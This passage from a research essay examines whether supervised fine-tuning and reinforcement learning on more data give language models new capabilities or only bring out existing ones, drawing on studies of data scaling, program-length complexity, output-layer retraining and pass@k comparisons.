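Short worked solutions to school math problems probably need less repetition than traces thousands of tokens long, so we can't determine from these results how much of the GSM8K curve comes from additional updates. But the results show that the confound can be large. Kopiczko and colleagues note that the small-data successes also repeated their data, with LIMO training for 15 epochs and s1 for five, so they involved more training than their dataset sizes suggest.

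### New examples still help when they are good

Kopiczko and colleagues also trained Olmo3-7B on math solutions from two teachers, a model with 8 billion weights and a much weaker one with 0.6 billion. With the stronger teacher, one pass through 6,400 solutions gave an average score of 10.6%. One pass through four times as many solutions raised the score to 13.3%, while four passes through the original 6,400 raised it to 24.1%. Both longer runs used 25,600 updates, so repetition improved the score more for the same amount of training.

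However, the best result with 25,600 updates was 35.5%, from 1,600 solutions repeated 16 times. Half as many solutions repeated 32 times gave 30.1%. This is direct evidence that new examples can help when the amount of training stays fixed, though only from one pair of runs. Using 3,200 solutions repeated 8 times gave 33.3%, probably because each solution was repeated too few times.

More data from the weak teacher stopped helping sooner. When the team raised the budget from 6,400 to 25,600 updates and allowed correspondingly larger datasets, the best average score fell from 21.6% to 20.8% with the weak teacher but rose from 26.1% to 35.5% with the strong one.

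A much larger experiment gives better evidence that data causes gains. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a math-focused base model with 7 billion weights on seven datasets of solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, ranging from 36,000 to 2.2 million samples. They trained on each dataset until accuracy stopped improving, usually after five or six epochs. The larger datasets still received more updates, but more training on the smaller ones would probably not have helped. This largely answers the objection that bigger datasets produce better results only because the model trains for longer.

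Accuracy kept rising across the seven datasets. The team increased both the number of distinct problems, x, and the number of solutions per problem, y, and fitted average accuracy on math and coding benchmarks as:

z = a·log₂x + b·log₂y + c

The formula explained 98.9% of the variation (R² = 0.989). It is a logarithmic law, not a power law, so each doubling adds a fixed number of points. But a formula with three constants will often fit seven data points well, and the researchers do not report how well a power law would have fit. The result is better evidence of steady gains with diminishing returns than of any exact formula.

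Liu and colleagues found a larger coefficient for new problems (4.8) than for additional solutions to old ones (2.6). They had rescaled both quantities by how much they varied across the seven datasets, so the coefficients depend on that spread and do not measure the gain from doubling either one. More solutions to old problems did help. The last dataset had about the same problems as the one before it but nearly twice as many solutions for each, and the AIME 2025 score rose from 41.3% to 49.3%.

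Part of this advantage disappeared after reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, the model trained on the largest dataset led one trained on a smaller dataset by 6.6 points before reinforcement learning, but by only 1.6 points after it. Liu and colleagues put the standard deviation of a single score on this test at about 0.7 points, so the remaining lead could be chance. If a developer plans to use reinforcement learning, benchmark scores measured right after SFT may greatly overstate the value of more fine-tuning data.

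The gains extend to software agents. In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a coding model with 32 billion weights on records of stronger models fixing bugs in real software projects. As the number of records grew from zero to 60,000, the model's success rate rose from 6.2% to 57.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The team describes the growth as logarithmic, with little further gain after 48,000 records.

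Some of that rise may come from the untrained model learning to operate the agent's tools, rather than from getting better at fixing bugs. The 6.2% also matches the score that Song and colleagues list for the original model in a different agent framework, so the comparison may include a change of software. The team trained for five epochs, so the number of updates presumably grew with the data here too. The late plateau is more informative, because by then neither more records nor more updates did much.

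### Where more data does little or harm

Whether more data helps depends first on the ability. *LIMA* found that more data didn't make chat responses more helpful, while Raghavendra and colleagues found that it improved math. These results are compatible. An earlier paper, *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data Composition* (2023), found both patterns, with math and coding improving as data increased and general abilities levelling off after roughly a thousand samples. It also found that mixing different kinds of data helped when data was scarce but could cause conflicts when it was plentiful. Raghavendra and colleagues trained on one task at a time, and they acknowledge that they don't know how this affects a model's other abilities.

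Reasoning scores can also level off early. *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yu, He et al., 2025) trained models that take images and text on visual math problems. SFT did better than reinforcement learning with 1,000 to 5,000 samples, and SFT on 2,000 samples roughly matched reinforcement learning on 20,000. But between 10,000 and 20,000 samples, SFT scores flattened or fell slightly while reinforcement learning kept improving. A model whose SFT scores have plateaued may therefore still improve with another training method.

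The effect of adding data depends on its quality. In *Front-Loading Reasoning* (Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2025), researchers at NVIDIA and several universities pre-trained models with 8 billion weights from scratch and fine-tuned them on different collections of reasoning data. For one model, doubling a large collection of mixed quality left the average score almost unchanged, at 33.0% against 32.8%, and cut the math score from 28.4% to 23.5%. Adding 0.4% more samples from a high-quality collection to another dataset raised the average from 42.7% to 43.0%. The drop in the math score is stronger evidence than this increase, which is too small to mean much on its own.

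Akter and colleagues also report a case in which more data helped. A model pre-trained without dedicated reasoning data improved from an average of 26.6% to 34.0% when they doubled its fine-tuning data. Some of this gain may have come from better data, because the same model reached 29.9% after ordinary fine-tuning on the high-quality collection. Even with doubled data, it trailed the weakest model that had reasoning data in its pre-training, which scored 37.3%. This supports LIMA's emphasis on pre-training, but it also shows that fine-tuning could still improve the weaker model.

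The better collection depends on the test. Averaged over the models with reasoning data in their pre-training, fine-tuning on the high-quality collection gave 58.7% on math, against 32.3% for the large, diverse one. On instruction following, the diverse collection did better, with 54.6% against 43.6%. Solutions with wrong answers can also be useful training data. Kopiczko and colleagues split their strong teacher's solutions by whether the final answer was right, and training on the wrong ones worked about as well. They suggest that the wrong solutions came from harder problems, which may have made them more useful.

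Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, that the structure and quality of reasoning data matter more than its quantity. They also warn that many of the underlying findings are correlational and mix several influences. For example, LIMO outperformed a model trained on 114,000 public examples, but its 800 examples differed from the public ones in selection as well as number. The result therefore shows that a small dataset can beat a large one, but not whether more examples of the same quality would have helped.

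## Do rising scores show new capabilities?

Even if new examples caused the whole gain in Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments, they could have done so through elicitation, which brings out an ability the model already had, or through capability creation, which gives the model an ability nobody could get it to show before. When a model's math score rises from 35% to 62%, it may have learned to solve new kinds of problems, or it may have become more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

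Accuracy alone can't separate these cases. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that both kinds of training can raise accuracy as the data grows. Both can also start from the same score, because a hidden ability looks just like a missing one until something brings it out. They propose measuring how much generalizable information a model absorbs from its training data:

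EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L)

Here ℓᵢ is the number of bits needed to encode the correct answer to example *i*, using the model's predictions just before it trains on that example. A more surprising answer takes more bits. L is the average number of bits the finished model needs for a new example. If the training answers are random, the sum is about zero, since learning them doesn't help with new examples. If the model already has a few candidate rules for a task, one example may be enough to pick out the right one. But a task with *n* separate concepts takes about *n* log *n* random examples to cover, and the examples can become more informative as coverage grows.

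These are toy models, but *Bits That Count* applies the same measure to real language models and reports that elicitation and teaching produce different patterns. When a model already has the ability, a few bits in a single example can unlock much of its best performance. Raghavendra and colleagues reported accuracy and error types but not this measure, so we can't use it to tell which of their curves show elicitation and which show teaching.

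### Lambert's case for elicitation

Nathan Lambert, a post-training researcher, thinks the superficial alignment hypothesis is wrong but that most post-training gains are still elicitation. In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* (2025), he compares a base model to a Formula 1 car. Teams start the season with a new chassis and engine, then gain most of their speed by improving the aerodynamics. His example is OLMoE Instruct, an open model whose average score rose from 35 to 48 through changes that left most of its pre-training unchanged.

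Lambert objects to LIMA's emphasis on style and small datasets. A few thousand examples can raise a model's scores on chat evaluations, but these gains don't always carry over to harder tasks. Post-training also changes much more than style. For example, reinforcement learning on math problems can get a base model to write out long chains of reasoning, which raises its scores on many other reasoning tests.

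His evidence for elicitation is mostly about efficiency. One project fine-tuned models on up to 14.3 million math examples, with most of the gain coming early, whereas reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can reach much higher scores. This suggests that the ability was already there, but the evidence is indirect. Gains would also slow if a model learned common skills first and rare ones later. And in reinforcement learning the model attempts each problem many times, so the number of problems understates the amount of training.

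Lambert accepts that post-training can teach new skills, citing Raghavendra and colleagues. But he thinks it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, and often safer to assume that it appeared in pre-training. That assumption is a sensible default for a developer, but it can't settle whether rising scores show new capabilities.

### The hypothesis restated in bits

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues replace the vague terms "knowledge" and "capabilities" with the length of a computer program. They define a task as sets of possible inputs and outputs, a probability for each input, and a function that scores each output. For school math, the inputs are word problems, and an answer scores 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. A program's score on the task is its average score over the inputs.

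The complexity of task T at a target score δ is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches that score:

C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

A program that solved 90% of word problems without a model would presumably be very long, since it would have to contain its own knowledge of English and arithmetic. If the program can use a model's weights θ without counting their length, the complexity becomes C(T_δ | θ), which may be far lower. The difference between the two complexities is the information the model contains about the task. The hypothesis is then that many complex tasks of practical interest need only a short program once the model is given.

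No algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program in general, so the team built programs and measured their lengths. Each length is an upper limit on the complexity. Some programs contained a prompt, and others contained fine-tuning examples or a small set of extra weights. The team compressed prompts and examples with the model, so text that the model predicts well took few bits. Python libraries didn't count toward the length. On this view, LIMA's small dataset and Lin and colleagues' prompt are two ways to write a short program.

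On GSM8K, a math benchmark, the untouched models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, to 72.2%. At least 2,800 of those bits were Python code, which leaves fewer than 200 bytes for the prompt or examples. That seems too little to teach a model arithmetic, so the result is strong evidence that the program elicited an ability the model already had. The result was similar for translation, where a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 22.6 to 34.4.

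Vergara-Browne and colleagues use these results to answer Raghavendra and colleagues. A short program can be enough to reach a high score even when the last few points require a much longer one. Olmo3-32B reached 72.2% with one program and 78.4% with another roughly 275 times as long, at about 1.2 million bits, the size of a small image file. Still larger programs brought no substantial improvement.

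### Where the restatement is weak

The difficulty of gaining the last few points can explain why scores keep rising with more data, but restating the hypothesis in terms of program length makes it hard to refute. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled way to choose a maximum program length or a minimum score, so they set neither. A defender can therefore accommodate an apparent counterexample by lowering the target score or allowing a longer program. Failing to find a short program is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because one may still exist. The team also couldn't estimate how long the programs would be without a model, so they assume that their tasks are complex without one.

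Program length also does not measure running time. A short program can contain the rules of Go and instructions to learn the game by self-play. A few kilobytes could be enough for superhuman play without a pre-trained model, even though the program would learn nearly everything while running. Similarly, a short script could train a language model with reinforcement learning for months, and whatever the model learned would count as superficial under this definition.

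The team also compared models before and after post-training, and found that post-trained models need much shorter programs to perform well. The pre-trained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score, while for the post-trained version, programs longer than 10,000 bits made little difference. But post-training also raised the best score. For SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, it rose from 58.4% to 82.8%. None of the team's programs brought the pre-trained model near 82.8%, so their results don't establish that this gain is elicitation.

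The increase also isn't clear evidence that post-training created new capabilities. The developers of both models had included GSM8K training data in post-training, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge. To separate out this effect, they tested two more tasks, English-to-French translation and e-SNLI, which involves judging whether one sentence follows from another. They plot these results but give no numbers or conclusion in the text. The pre-trained checkpoint also seems to come from the end of SmolLM3's first training stage. The developers then trained the model on another 3.2 trillion tokens before post-training, and this extra training may account for some of the 24 points.

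### Retraining only the output layer

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) froze all of a base model except its output layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token. They then trained this layer to imitate the token probabilities of the model's aligned version. They count the knowledge this training recovers as superficial, because the output layer can change the choice of words but not how the model combines information from earlier text.

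| | Base model | Base model with new output layer | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B: math (GSM8K) | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| Llama-2-13B: math (GSM8K) | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| Llama-2-7B: truthfulness | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| Llama-2-13B: truthfulness | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| Llama-2-7B: toxicity score (lower is better) | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama-2-13B: toxicity score (lower is better) | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

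The new output layer recovered all of the improvement in safety and toxicity. On average, it recovered 78% of the gain in truthfulness and 58% of the gain in math. In one problem about the cost of pastries, the base model just added the prices per dozen. With the new output layer, it set out the right steps and found the right subtotals of $204, $160 and $330, but added them to get $894 instead of $694. The aligned model got the sum right. Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment also improves reasoning and the use of context.

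Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that this is a poor way to find short programs. When they retrained only the output layer of Olmo3-7B for GSM8K, the resulting program was neither short nor accurate compared with their other programs. They see no reason to limit "superficial" to what a linear layer can extract.

The reply seems right about elicitation. A prompt changes what every layer computes without altering any weights, so a model can have an ability that its output layer alone can't bring out. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the performance gap between a pre-trained model and a fine-tuned one. The 42% of the math gain that Chen and colleagues could not recover therefore need not be a new capability. Their toxicity and safety results are more informative because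 they show that very shallow changes are enough in those areas.

### Giving the base model more attempts

A more direct test is to let the base model try each problem many times. The measure pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 99.9% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. If training raises pass@1 but not pass@k for large *k*, it has probably made existing abilities more reliable. If the trained model solves problems that the base model fails to solve in hundreds of attempts, this points to a new capability. Most research using this test concerns reinforcement learning, so it bears only indirectly on Raghavendra and colleagues' SFT curves.

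Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this test on math, coding and visual reasoning. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems when given few attempts, but the base models they started from overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one math benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

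Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest GSM8K problems it solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. The result also held in coding, where a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by chance. They also argue that the base model could already produce the trained model's solutions, because it assigned them a high probability, but they checked this on only two problems.

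Yue and colleagues found a different result for distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions. A model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces scored well above its base model at every number of attempts. Because distillation is a form of SFT, this suggests that SFT can extend the range of problems a model can solve. However, some of the gap may be due to the base model's short context. Liu and colleagues note that it supports only 4,096 tokens, which leaves little room for long reasoning.

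Other researchers argue that reinforcement learning can also create capabilities. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites *ProRL* (2025) as evidence that prolonged training can bring out behaviours that extensive sampling doesn't find in the base model. Liu and colleagues also found that their model stayed ahead of the SFT model it started from as the number of attempts grew. On AIME 2025, its lead shrank from 8.3 points with 8 attempts to 1.2 with 128, which they attribute to the test's small range of possible answers. On a coding benchmark, the lead was still 5 points with 128 attempts, and the trained model solved more than ten problems that the SFT model had failed on every attempt.

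These ten or so problems are suggestive, but a model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average will fail 128 attempts in a row about half the time. The comparison also begins with a model already fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so it doesn't show what the original base model could do. That starting point can't fully explain the disagreement, however, because Yue and colleagues saw their usual pattern in a coding model that also started from a distilled model. The training method probably matters as well.

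### Newer results from 2026

The largest recent comparison favours elicitation. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 pairs of base and post-trained models on tasks that require several rounds of tool use, giving the base models a simple prompt and a more forgiving way to call tools. On WebShop, an online shopping task, the base version of Gemma-4-31B solved over 85% of tasks at least once in 128 attempts, against 56% for the post-trained version. Post-training did make the model more consistent, increasing the share of tasks it solved every time from 0% to 26%.

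In 36 of 42 combinations of model and benchmark, the post-trained model gained less from extra attempts than the base model did. A model that succeeds early has less to gain from trying again, so the base model did not necessarily solve more tasks in all 36. The team also switched off the post-trained models' extended reasoning, but the comparison still shows that base models can do much more than their single-attempt scores suggest.

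*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a possible explanation for why reliability comes at the expense of range. It models reinforcement learning as shifting probability among strategies that many problems share, and proves that once strategies are specialized, any update that raises pass@1 must make success less likely on some problem. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the losses are mainly on problems the base model solves only occasionally. So a trained model could have learned something new even if it solves no more problems than its base model, because losses on some problems could offset gains on others.

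The results of reinforcement learning can depend on the starting checkpoint and the training method. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning after SFT raised pass@1 on GSM8K but lowered pass@32, while applying it directly to the pre-trained checkpoint raised both. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that standard methods can't extend a model's abilities beyond the base model's limits because a problem the model never solves gives it no reward to learn from. A curriculum is meant to overcome this by ordering problems so that easier ones prepare the model for harder ones.

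A practitioners' report, *What Broke & Why* (2026), gives a small example of the standard result. With 64 attempts at each of 30 problems, the base model solved 20 and the trained model solved 19, including none of the ten that the base model had missed. The team cancelled a longer training run as a result, but they hadn't tried ProRL's method, which uses more steps and more varied tasks.

*Primitives and Paths* (2026) suggests that whether reinforcement learning creates capabilities may depend on what the base model can already do. It cites earlier experiments in which a model had the individual skills for a task but had never seen them combined. Reinforcement learning taught it new combinations that carried over to other tasks. Whether this counts as eliciting a capability or creating one depends on whether "capability" refers to the individual skills or to their combination.

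### Reweighting behaviour or extending it

In May 2026, Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, proposed asking whether training reweights behaviours that a model can already reach or extends what it can reach. They start from a standard result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The ideal outcome gives each response *y* a probability

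q(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

where p₀ is the response's probability under the original model, R is its reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that a wrong answer is 1,000 times as likely as the right one, the right answer earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0, and β is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of the right answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which makes it 22 times as likely as the wrong one. The score jumps even though the model could already produce the answer.

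If p₀ is zero, no reward can raise it. But language models give almost every text a tiny probability, so Li and Liu use "accessible support", the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce with a limited budget for sampling, search and training. Making a behaviour in this set more likely is elicitation, even if the behaviour was rare before. Creation adds behaviours to the set, for instance through search, tools, feedback on intermediate steps or new information.

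They argue that SFT and reinforcement learning can each add new capabilities or amplify existing ones. SFT on a stronger model's solutions may teach the student behaviours it would never have produced, which fits Yue and colleagues' distillation result. Reinforcement learning with a strong penalty may only amplify behaviours the model already has. A higher score therefore isn't enough to show that training created a capability.

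The proposal is conceptual, and Li and Liu offer no single way to measure accessible support. The answer also depends on how many attempts the base model gets. If it finds a solution once in 1,000 attempts, it has a 12% chance of finding it in 128 attempts and is almost certain to find it in 10,000. Researchers who stop at 128 would probably call a later improvement creation, while those who run 10,000 would call it elicitation. Raghavendra and colleagues report no test of how many of the same problems the base model could solve with repeated attempts, so their math curves don't show whether the gains were creation or elicitation at either limit.
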